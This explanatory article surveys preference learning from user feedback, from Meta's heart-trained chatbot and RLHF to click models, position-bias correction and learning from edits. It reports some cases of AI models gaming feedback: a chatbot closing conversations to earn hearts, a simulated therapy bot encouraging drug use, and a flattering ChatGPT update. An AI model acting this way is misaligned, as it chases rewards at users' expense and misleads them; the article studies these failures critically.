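# Preference learning from user feedback, with safety constraints and regularisation against value drift

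## How a system learns from its users, and what can drift

Preference learning from user feedback trains software on its users' reactions. A video site logs which clips viewers finish, a code editor logs which suggestions programmers keep, and a chatbot logs thumbs, hearts and complaints. The developer then adjusts the system to produce more of what drew good reactions and less of what drew bad ones. This has long been standard practice for recommender systems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) expect the makers of large language models to follow, because they have much the same incentives.

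The process is a loop with five steps. The system acts, a user reacts, software records the reaction, a scoring rule turns the record into a number, and the developer uses the number to update the system and deploys it again. The next round begins with a slightly different system and users who have slightly more experience with it. Small changes in either the system or its users can add up over many rounds.

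### One reply, followed round the loop

Meta has published an unusually full account of the feedback loop behind its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose to train on heart emoji reactions. Suppose a woman asks the chatbot to help her word a birthday message to her sister.

Given the conversation so far, the language model behind the chatbot assigns a probability to every possible reply to her request, and the chatbot sends one sampled according to those probabilities. Researchers call a system viewed this way a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Training a policy changes those probabilities.

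Users of the chatbot can press and hold a message they like and pick a heart, though only about 0.1% of messages get one. A heart is explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives on purpose, like a thumbs-up or a star rating. Copying the text and leaving, or asking for something shorter, is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour from which a developer infers a preference although nobody asked the user to judge. Han and colleagues call hearts implicit feedback, but they are explicit by this definition because the user means to pass judgement.

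The software now stores the reply with the label 1, along with her request and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Any reply without a heart gets the label 0. This record is crude, because a reply gets a 0 whether the user hated it or was happy with it and put the phone away. Han and colleagues collected a million labelled replies. Nearly all of them would have been zeros at the natural rate, so they raised the share of hearts to 10%.

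Labels exist only for replies that users have already seen, but training also requires scores for new ones. The Meta team therefore trained a second, smaller language model, called P[Love], to estimate the probability of a heart from the conversation and the reply. P[Love] is a reward model, which means that it predicts how much people will like a response, and its scores are used to train the policy. Hearts are a hundred times more common in its training data than in real chats, so its raw output will overstate the chance of a heart unless rescaled. It is more useful for comparing replies than for predicting how many hearts they will get.

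In the last step the policy writes four candidate replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the best of the four more probable. Han and colleagues repeated this for roughly 10,000 steps, with batches of 128. By this stage the birthday message only slightly changes how the reward model scores replies in that tone, but this change affects the policy even in conversations that have nothing to do with birthdays. The heart is also one of several influences on the policy. The same run rewards helpfulness and safety, and applies a KL penalty when the policy moves away from the model it started as.

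Before a developer releases a new version to everyone, it usually runs an A/B test. It assigns users at random to different versions and compares what they do, so that differences between the groups come from the versions and not from who chose them. Meta's test had three arms of at least a million prompts each, which differed only in how much weight training had put on hearts. Compared with no weight, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. Data from this many real users is about as good as evidence gets in this field, but an A/B test only shows effects on what the developer measures. For ChatGPT, those measures include thumbs ratings, choices between two replies side by side, and patterns of use, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

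Han and colleagues do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. The heart score is a proxy reward, a measurable score that a developer optimises in place of the user's real benefit. It worked well as a measure. Across ten versions of the model, none of them trained for hearts, the average P[Love] score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. Once the team trained against the score, the chatbot began to end conversations for no reason, with closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This happened most in the version with the larger weight, and probably arose because users often give a heart as they sign off on a warm note. Such a farewell may well earn hearts without helping a user who had another question.

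New habits like this one are why developers care about on-policy data, which is feedback on outputs from the same model version they are updating. Reactions to last month's model contain little about a farewell that it never wrote. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) describes how the code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete model, and explains that the formula for the direction of each update holds only if the sampled outputs come from the policy being trained. Because each update makes the old samples off-policy, Cursor deployed a new version and gathered fresh reactions in one and a half to two hours, at a time when most providers released a model every few months. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a full cycle of about five hours for Composer, the company's coding agent, including a set of tests before each release.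 They add that staler data would raise the risk of over-optimisation, which means pushing a behaviour past the point where it is useful.

### Paid comparisons, and the turn to users

The older way to get a reward model goes through paid annotators, and its usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An annotator reads a prompt with two replies and marks the better one. That gives an order but no amounts, and training needs amounts. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out as follows. Suppose that every reply has a hidden score *r*. Then the probability that a judge prefers reply *i* to reply *j* is

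$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

When two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer has a network score both replies, then computes the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the network scored the chosen reply two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below, in which case training raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle into a ranking.

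The formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, therefore recommends reading the scores as comparisons or fixing a zero by convention. A high score does not guarantee a good reply because, as Lambert notes, the winner of a pair is often the less bad of two wrong answers.

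The method works, but it is expensive. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A smaller contract costs about half a million dollars, and the data may arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, while the model it describes is already changing. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback costs the provider nothing to label. It also comes from whichever version is live, and there is a lot of it. Cursor's autocomplete model alone handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, and each was a chance to see what a programmer did next.

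Money is probably not the deepest reason to learn from users, though. Annotators apply guidelines that researchers wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgements may not match what everyday users want from a chatbot. Simulation has a similar limitation. Developers can build a convincing copy of a programmer's computer for a coding model to practise on, but Jackson and colleagues found the programmer much harder to imitate. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that neither more expensive annotation nor more faithful simulation can cover the variety of real use. That argument is hard to fault, but it does not establish that what users reward is good for them. Williams and colleagues also list a commercial motive, since satisfied users come back, and that motive applies whether or not the satisfaction is deserved.

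Feedback from users has two drawbacks compared with feedback from professionals. Some applications occasionally show two answers and ask which is better, but most users react to a single reply, so there is no pair to put into the Bradley-Terry formula and training needs another objective. Users also judge less carefully than professionals. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares training on casual, user-style comments with training on precise, reviewer-style ones. Training on the casual comments led to accuracy 2.5 points lower on mathematics problems, though the model still did better than before training. Another language model wrote both sets of comments, so the experiment measures the effect of comment style, not of feedback from actual users.

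One user's complaint may not apply to other users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted corrections and complaints from real conversations and used a language model to classify which should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model put 47.9% in that group, and a human annotator who checked 165 of its classifications agreed with 86.1% of them. Much of the remaining feedback reflects individual preferences, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. That correction is useful for serving the same user but should not be applied to the next one. Earlier work had found this kind of feedback too noisy to help, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues defend it and attribute that finding partly to how researchers had evaluated the feedback.

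### Two things that can drift

Value drift occurs when, over repeated training on feedback, a system's behaviour moves away from what its users would endorse on reflection. "Value" has its everyday moral sense here, but in reinforcement learning it also means a numerical estimate of future reward. Lambert warns that papers do not always distinguish the two.

Williams and colleagues showed in simulation how user feedback can weaken safety training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model whose safety training had held up in almost all their tests, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a user tells a therapy-style chatbot that they strongly want to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and gives good feedback if the chatbot supports the idea. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging it. A language model played every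 user, and in this version of the experiment all the simulated users rewarded the harmful answer, so the result shows how fast safety training can weaken under such feedback, but not how common the feedback is. A milder problem occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, then withdrew it within days.

Preference shift is a change in users' own preferences that the system's outputs help to cause. For example, a man opens a video app for cooking clips, and the app also shows him some fishing videos. He watches a little, the app offers more, and by spring he is searching for fishing videos himself. His clicks are sincere, and he may be glad of the new hobby. The worry is that a system scored on clicks can raise its score either by serving users' existing tastes or by moving users towards tastes that are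 easier to serve, and the score can't be used to tell which happened.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, but human preferences, Lambert writes, "constantly drift throughout their experiences". He suspects that even paid annotators' preferences shift as they label one example after another, and lists the effect of this repetition as an open question.

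A developer can detect value drift by giving the old and new versions of a system the same prompts and comparing the answers. That comparison does not reveal preference shift, which has to be detected by measuring the same people before and after they use the system, preferably alongside similar people who did not use it. Either change can happen without the other. A recommender that nobody has retrained for a year can still change what its audience likes, and a chatbot can become more flattering while its users' preferences stay the same. When both happen together, the problem is harder to detect, because people who have come to like flattery will rate the flattering version highly.

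Developers mainly use penalties and constraints to keep an optimised system within bounds. A penalty subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with something unwanted, such as distance from an earlier version of the model, so training can still favour a policy with more of it if the extra reward is large enough. A constraint sets a limit on a measured harm, and training searches for the best policy within that limit, however much reward a policy outside it would earn. The choice of what to measure matters as much as the choice of tool. For example, a recommender that nobody has retrained is at distance zero from its earlier version, so a penalty on that distance would be zero even if the recommender had been changing people's tastes for a year.

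## Learning from clicks and other passive behaviour

Clicks, purchases and viewing times are plentiful because users produce them through ordinary use. They record what people chose, but developers learn far less from them about what people turned down. A television viewer who did not watch a cookery programme may dislike cookery, or she may have been out that evening or unaware that the programme existed.

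Hu, Koren and Volinsky had no ratings to learn from when they built the television recommender described in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008). They had only four weeks of channel changes from about 300,000 digital set-top boxes. With star ratings, a developer can ignore the films a user never rated, because people rate films they hated as well as films they loved. If a developer ignores the programmes a user never watched, the viewing records contain only positive examples, and a model can fit those perfectly by predicting that everybody likes everything.

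Counting every unwatched programme as a dislike is no better. The service aired about 17,000 programmes in those weeks, which gives roughly five billion pairs of box and programme, but only 32 million of those pairs had any viewing. More than 99% of the labels would therefore be dislikes, most of them for programmes the household had never considered. Meta's heart model learned from labels of this kind. They are harmless if the aim is to predict hearts, but they cause problems when a developer treats the prediction as a measure of what people like.

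### Two ways to use the gaps

Hu and colleagues kept the gaps and gave them little weight. Let $r_{ui}$ be the number of times that user $u$ watched programme $i$, with fractions for partial viewing. They split this number in two. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if there was any viewing and 0 if there was none, and the confidence in that preference is

$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

With α at 40, a value that worked well in experiments, a programme that a household watched twice has a confidence of 81, and an unwatched one has a confidence of 1. The viewing count is used to set the confidence because it is a poor measure of how much someone likes a programme. Someone may watch her favourite film once and a fairly good series every week, but the weekly viewing is stronger evidence that she likes the series than the single viewing is that she likes the film.

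The model is a matrix factorisation. It gives each user a list of numbers $x_u$ and each programme a list $y_i$ of the same length, typically between 20 and 200, and predicts the preference by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training looks for the lists that minimise

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

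The first sum is the squared error over all five billion pairs, each multiplied by its confidence. The second penalises large numbers, so that the model does not memorise the data. An error on the twice-watched programme adds 81 times as much to the first sum as an equal error on an unwatched one. The model can therefore predict that a household will strongly like a programme it has never watched, if similar households watch it often, because doing so adds little to the sum. When the programme lists are fixed, an exact formula gives the best user lists, and vice versa. Hu and colleagues alternated between the two about ten times, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of actual viewings, rather than to all five billion pairs.

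Hu and colleagues tested the model on the following week, after removing programmes that a household had already watched. The model ranked everything on offer for each household, and the score was the average position of what people went on to watch, where 0% is the top of the list and random order gives 50%. Listing programmes by popularity scored 16.5%. A factor model that described each household and each programme with 100 numbers scored 13.4% when predicting raw viewing counts, 10.5% when predicting plain zeros and ones, and 8.6% with confidence weights. The test used real viewers, but it only measured how well the model predicts what they would have watched anyway. Hu and colleagues point out that a recommender is supposed to find things people would otherwise have missed, and they could not observe how viewers reacted to its suggestions.

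The data on watched programmes also needed correcting, because a television often stays on after its owner has fallen asleep. The team halved the weight of the third programme in a row on the same channel and reduced the weight of the fifth to almost nothing.

Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, a paper first presented in 2009, object to giving the gaps any target value. The items that a user has not yet clicked are the ones a recommender has to rank, and a model flexible enough to fit its training data exactly would score all of them 0. Such systems work only because developers stop them from fitting too well. Rendle and colleagues train on comparisons instead. If user $u$ clicked item $i$ and did not click item $j$, they assume that she prefers $i$ to $j$. They assume nothing about two items she clicked, or two she did not. Training maximises

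$$\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj})}} \;-\; \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{ui}$ is the model's score for item $i$ and $\Theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry formula, with a click history in place of the paid annotator. When two items have equal scores, the pair pulls on them with a strength of 0.5. When the clicked item is already two points ahead, the strength falls to 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs that are still in the wrong order.

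The television data would yield roughly half a trillion such pairs, so Rendle and colleagues draw them at random and stop long before using them all. Random order also helps because working through one user at a time means many updates in a row to the same user and item, which slows learning. They report that their method produced better rankings than the usual training methods did with the same kinds of model.

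The pairwise method suits ranking better, though in this basic form it ignores how often a user watched an item. Neither method distinguishes an item the user saw and passed over from one she never saw. Hu and colleagues gave every unwatched item the same confidence of 1, mainly to save computation, and suggested that a more careful version would account for which items had been available to the viewer.

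### Correcting for position

In search results and feeds, the chance that a user sees an item depends heavily on where the system put it. Researchers call the resulting distortion in click data "position bias". Suppose a shop shows item A at rank 1, where every visitor looks, and item B at rank 4, where a quarter of them look. After 1,000 visits, A has 100 clicks and B has 40. A system trained on the raw click rates, 0.10 and 0.04, would keep A on top. But only about 250 visitors saw B, so the click rate among people who saw the item is 0.16 for B and 0.10 for A, which means B is better.

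Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned this arithmetic into a training method for search engines. In their simplest model, a user clicks a result if and only if she examines it and finds it relevant, and the chance of examination depends only on rank:

$$P(\text{click at rank } k) = p_k \times P(\text{relevant})$$

The propensity $p_k$ is here the chance that a user examines rank $k$. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by its propensity. Each of B's clicks counts as four, because for every person who saw B and clicked, about three more would have clicked if they had looked that far down.

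To judge a new ranking system $S$ from old logs, Joachims and colleagues compute

$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{y \text{ clicked}} \frac{\text{rank of } y \text{ under } S}{p_{\text{rank of } y \text{ when shown}}}$$

over $n$ logged searches. The numerator is the place that the new system would give a clicked result, so a lower total is better. The denominator is the chance that the user examined the place where the result stood at the time. A relevant result at rank 4 enters the sum in only a quarter of searches, but with a weight of four, so on average it counts once, as it would if everybody read the whole page. An unclicked result adds nothing. This disposes of the missing-click problem, because nobody has to decide what the absence of a click meant.

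The method tolerates a good deal of careless clicking. If users sometimes click irrelevant results, the estimate is wrong in absolute terms, but with enough data it still puts the better of two systems first, as long as users who look at a result are more likely to click it if it is relevant. Trust bias is harder to handle. People tend to think a result is relevant because the search engine placed it high, so rank affects both whether they look at a result and whether they click it once they have looked. The simple model leaves this out, but Joachims and colleagues describe an extension that covers it.

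The shop has to estimate the propensities. Clicks at rank 4 may be rare because few people look there or because the results there are bad, and an ordinary log can't separate the two causes. To separate them, the shop could swap A from rank 1 down to rank 4 for a random share of visitors. A is as relevant as before, so any fall in its clicks must come from the position. If its click rate drops from 10% to 2.5%, people examine rank 4 a quarter as often as rank 1. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant leaves the order of the systems unchanged. Joachims and colleagues ran such swaps for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles, exchanging the top result with one at a random rank down to 21. The lowest propensity they found was about 0.12.

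Small propensities are a problem because a few clicks then carry enormous weight. For an item that a share $r$ of its viewers would click, the corrected rate from $n$ views has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{r}{p} - r^2\right)$$

which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. In the shop, B's corrected rate of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.025, against 0.009 for A, so the data favour B without quite settling the matter. If people examined B's position only 1% of the time, 1,000 views would bring one or two clicks, and a single extra click would raise the corrected rate by 0.10. A ranking system trained on such estimates may do worse in use than the one it replaces, so developers need safeguards when they deploy it.

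A common remedy is clipping, which replaces any propensity below a chosen floor with the floor. This makes the estimate less variable but brings back some of the bias. With a floor of 0.5, B's corrected rate would be 0.08, and A would again wrongly score higher than B.

Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks, generated from a Yahoo collection of searches with human relevance judgements. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted method approached the quality of a system trained on the judgements, while the unweighted one hardly improved, because more data reduces random error but not position bias. On small samples, however, ignoring the bias gave better rankings than correcting for it without clipping. Overestimating the small propensities did little damage, but underestimating them could do a lot.

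They then trained on 21 days of real clicks from the article search engine and compared systems by interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and credits the system whose results attract more clicks. The weighted system beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. Against a system trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95 and lost 60, with 102 ties. The numbers are modest and come from one specialised site, but they are based on real users, and the second comparison isolates the effect of the weighting.

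Results at a larger scale have been less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) describes a test by the creators of a very large set of search logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. On these logs, the best-known corrections overall did not perform significantly better than a language model trained on raw clicks. However, the test used a ready-made estimate of position bias from a software library instead of one measured on Baidu's own pages. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theory, but it suggests that the correction may not help unless the swaps are run first.

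### Replies that nobody copied

A chatbot usually gives one reply at a time, so there is no rank to correct for, but users still respond to some kinds of reply more readily than others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying as their example. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but they rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, even one they enjoyed. A reward model that counts every uncopied reply as disliked will tend to score conversation too low.

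Their method, ImplicitRM, starts from the same kind of product as the examination model. A copy occurs only if the user likes the reply and is also disposed to act on it. A copied reply must therefore be a liked one. An uncopied reply belongs to one of three groups:

- the user disliked it, and would have copied a good one;
- the user liked it, but was not going to copy anything;
- the user disliked it, and was not going to copy anything.

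Nobody can observe which group a given reply is in, so ImplicitRM works with probabilities. Two small networks on top of a frozen language model estimate the chance $\hat{y}$ that the user likes the reply and the chance $\hat{t}$ that she is disposed to act. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the probability that an uncopied reply was nevertheless a liked one is

$$w = \frac{\hat{y}\,(1 - \hat{t})}{1 - \hat{y}\,\hat{t}}$$

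Take a reply with $\hat{y}$ at 0.8. If it answers a factual question, where $\hat{t}$ might be 0.9, the missing copy is bad news and $w$ falls to 0.29. In a casual chat with $\hat{t}$ at 0.1, the missing copy means almost nothing and $w$ stays at 0.78. The reward model then trains on these soft labels, with $w$ set to 1 for every copied reply:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ w_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1 - w_i) \log (1 - \hat{y}_i) \Big]$$

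The second network trains in the same way on the probability that the user was disposed to act. After each update, the procedure recalculates the group probabilities and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from everyone's true preferences. The proof requires the group probabilities to be correct, which is a strong assumption because the logs contain information only about the product of $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{t}$. A copy rate of 20% could equally mean that 80% of users like a reply and a quarter of those copy it, or that 25% like it and 80% of those copy it. The search engine could resolve this kind of ambiguity by swapping results. ImplicitRM has no comparable experiment, so it must separate liking from acting using whatever regularities its networks learn across many replies.

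The published tests use simulated feedback, so they do not settle whether those regularities are enough. Wang and colleagues split the replies in three existing preference datasets into liked and disliked at each dataset's median score. They then generated artificial copies and hid the true labels during training. The scores measure helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. The results below are values of R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model accounts for.

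| Dataset | Uncopied replies counted as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM performs much better than the naive method but only slightly better than the best rival. On HelpSteer, inverse propensity weighting and Rendle's pairwise method both did worse than no correction, so the older remedies cannot be assumed to work here. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method was greatest when copies were scarce. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when a tenth of liked replies were copied and about 0.10 when nine tenths were. This is promising for real chatbots, where feedback is probably even scarcer.

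But the simulation leaves out the behaviour that motivated the method. A simulated user's chance of acting depends only on whether they truly like the reply, not on whether the conversation is factual or casual. Every liked reply in a dataset therefore has the same chance of being copied, which is close to the uniform condition that the competing methods need and that Wang and colleagues say real feedback violates. In UltraFeedback, even the "true" preferences are scores from GPT-4. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover hidden labels when users act according to this simple rule, but no trial on real copy logs has yet shown that it recovers what people liked.

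Wang and colleagues also used their reward models to train two small chat models to be safer. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content, one of them gave safe responses 93% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM, against 84% with the naive reward model. Another language model judged the responses and counted any refusal as safe. There was no matching test on harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests in general.

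### Mouse movements and gaze

Copying requires a decision, but Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for preferences in behaviour that users barely notice. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to question language models about topics the workers had chosen from a list. Roughly ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse and a webcam-based estimate of where on the page the worker was looking. The workers also stated their preference after each answer, so the researchers could check the recorded behaviour against it. The dataset covers 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer tasks from 59 workers.

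In 695 comparisons the workers saw two answers side by side. A reward model given only the text predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, barely above chance, because all the answers came from capable models and the workers did not know the topics well. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, reached 64% using mouse and gaze features and the lengths of the texts. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. The mouse features were more useful than the gaze features, probably because readers have to move the pointer into a long answer to scroll it. Accuracy was 63% without gaze and 61% without the mouse.

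The nine-point gain is probably somewhat too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons later used for testing, and the forest that used every feature reached only 61%. The two figures being compared also come from different kinds of model. Adding the behavioural features to the text model raised its accuracy from 55% to 59%. Some features cover the time when workers were marking their preferences, which ordinary chatbot users do not do.

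The sample is also small and uneven. The team kept 59 of 83 workers after quality checks, and 27 people had completed 80% of the tasks. All were paid to read and compare answers while a camera tracked their eyes. People asking a chatbot for help at work may move the mouse differently, and they may linger on an answer because it is confusing. Even when an answer does interest them, they may not judge it a good one on reflection.

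Chang and colleagues also tested whether the better predictions would improve a language model. They trained eight small models to make the predicted favourite in each pair of answers more probable and the other less probable, then had GPT-4.1 mini score the results out of ten. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12. Predictions that used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35, and adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19. The workers' own stated choices raised it by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which could give more weight to confident predictions, whereas the stated choices had no measure of confidence. If so, the 0.35 gain is partly due to the weighting and not only to the mouse data.

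The forest is also harder to use in practice than Meta's heart model, because it cannot score a reply until somebody has read it. Each new round of training therefore requires people to read new answers while the software records their behaviour.

A developer could easily collect such records, since any website can log pointer movements. The workers in this study had agreed to the tracking under a protocol approved by a university ethics board, and the researchers stored no video and anonymised the data before releasing it. Chang and colleagues warn that their results may encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without consent. Users who press a heart know they are giving the company feedback, but they may not realise that pausing over a paragraph also gives it information.

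## Learning from edits and accepted suggestions

An edit shows what the user wanted instead of the system's suggestion, while a click shows only which of the available items the user chose. Suppose a writing assistant drafts "Could you possibly send me the report by Friday?" and the user changes it to "Please send the report by Friday." The edit shows that the user accepted the deadline but wanted a different opening, and it supplies that opening. The user also had a reason to get it right, since the email was going out under his name.

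The reason for an edit can still be unclear. This user may dislike roundabout requests in general, or he may have made the edit because he knows the colleague well. If he had sent the draft unchanged, we could not tell from the logs whether he liked it or was in a hurry.

### Demonstration, preference and cost

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to train a language model on a log of edits. Each entry contains a request $x$, the assistant's draft $y$ and the user's edited version $y'$.

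A developer can treat $y'$ as a demonstration of what the assistant should have written, and train the policy to make such texts more probable. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning. Drafts that users left unchanged also count as demonstrations.

The developer can instead treat the edit as a preference for $y'$ over $y$, which gives the pair that most chatbot feedback lacks. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. It maximises the average of

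$$\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the version of the policy that wrote the drafts. A text's score is the amount by which training has raised its log-probability, multiplied by a constant β. If the user changed nothing, the two scores are equal whatever the policy does, so an unedited draft has no effect on this kind of training.

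The developer can also count the changes and use the total as a penalty. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. In the email, the distance is four word edits, because "Please" replaces "Could", and "you", "possibly" and "me" are deleted. A model learns to predict this penalty for any draft, and reinforcement learning then makes drafts with high predicted penalties less probable.

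The choice of training method matters most when users fix only part of a draft. Suppose a user rewrites the opening line but leaves a dull second paragraph. Supervised fine-tuning would train the assistant to write the dull paragraph again. DPO would use only the information that the user preferred the new version to the old one. The edit-cost model would treat the draft as nearly right because it needed few changes.

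To say more than this, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. They call it the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^{*}(y' \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user who receives $y$ turns it into $y'$, and $\pi^{*}$ is an ideal policy. If the ideal policy makes the direct request four times as probable as the roundabout one, then users turn the roundabout version into the direct one four times as often as they do the reverse. The ideal policy is

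$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the expected edit cost and β also sets the strength of a KL penalty. "Ideal" therefore means that a text needs few edits and is not too improbable under the reference model. A mistake that users never notice costs nothing, so the ideal policy has no reason to avoid it.

The assumption is strong because the right-hand side of the balance equation depends on β and the reference model. The developer chose both, and it is hard to see why real users' editing would match them. Misra and colleagues construct an example in which the equation holds, but they do not check it against records of people's edits. They compare the assumption's role to that of the Bradley-Terry model, another convenient simplification.

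They assume as well that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some probability γ of producing the best possible response. It follows that editing brings the assistant's texts closer to the ideal:

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi^{*} \rVert \le (1 - \gamma)\, \lVert \pi - \pi^{*} \rVert$$

In this formula, $q \circ \pi$ is the distribution of texts after editing, and the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the drafts are at a distance of 0.5 from the ideal and γ is 0.8, the edited texts are within 0.1 of it. If γ is 0.1, the edited texts are only guaranteed to be within 0.45, which is little better than the drafts' 0.5.

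Supervised fine-tuning copies the edited texts, so it inherits whatever distance remains, and a larger log does not remove it. DPO has no such floor. Under the balance equation the pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model, with

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

but the number of edits it needs grows when the trained policy can produce texts unlike those in the log. The guarantee for the cost method does not use the balance equation. It is strongest when edit cost is a simple function of the text and the reference model already gives good responses a fair probability. To avoid trusting the cost model on unfamiliar texts, the analysis assigns each text the highest cost that is consistent with the log. Misra and colleagues consider this impractical to compute and left the cost method out of their experiments. All three results are upper limits on error, so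 they suggest which method will do better in a given case but do not prove it.

Since each method has a different weakness, Misra and colleagues combine them in two ways. Early ensembling trains one policy on the DPO and supervised objectives together. Late ensembling trains several policies separately and chooses among them while people use the assistant. For each request it picks the policy with the lowest value of

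$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

where $C$ is the policy's total edit cost so far, $N$ is the number of times the assistant has used it, and $t$ is the number of the current request. The subtracted term is large for a policy with few trials, so each one gets a fair hearing before the assistant settles on the cheapest.

In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote summaries and emails, and a larger language model played the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on a hidden list, such as bullet points or an informal tone, while a "weak" user satisfied only a random selection of them. Training used 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, and every test used 200 requests from a strong user. The figures below are edits per word of the assistant's response, averaged over three runs, so lower is better.

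| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the strong user's edits nearly halved the editing of summaries, while fine-tuning on the weak user's edits barely reduced it, as the theory predicts. DPO did well on emails, but on the strong user's summaries it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO or early ensembling tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the team trimmed repetition from every method's outputs before scoring them.

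Early ensembling was much the best method for summaries but achieved almost nothing on the weak user's emails. Late ensembling had the smallest worst-case shortfall, but its lead over the next best method (0.159 against 0.161) was well within the variation between runs. On the strong user's emails, it averaged slightly worse than every policy it was choosing among. Results there varied widely, and trying out the weaker policies hurts performance when there are only 200 requests. The overall pattern held when a different language model simulated the user. But both simulated users edited to satisfy a fixed written list, and people are unlikely to be so consistent.

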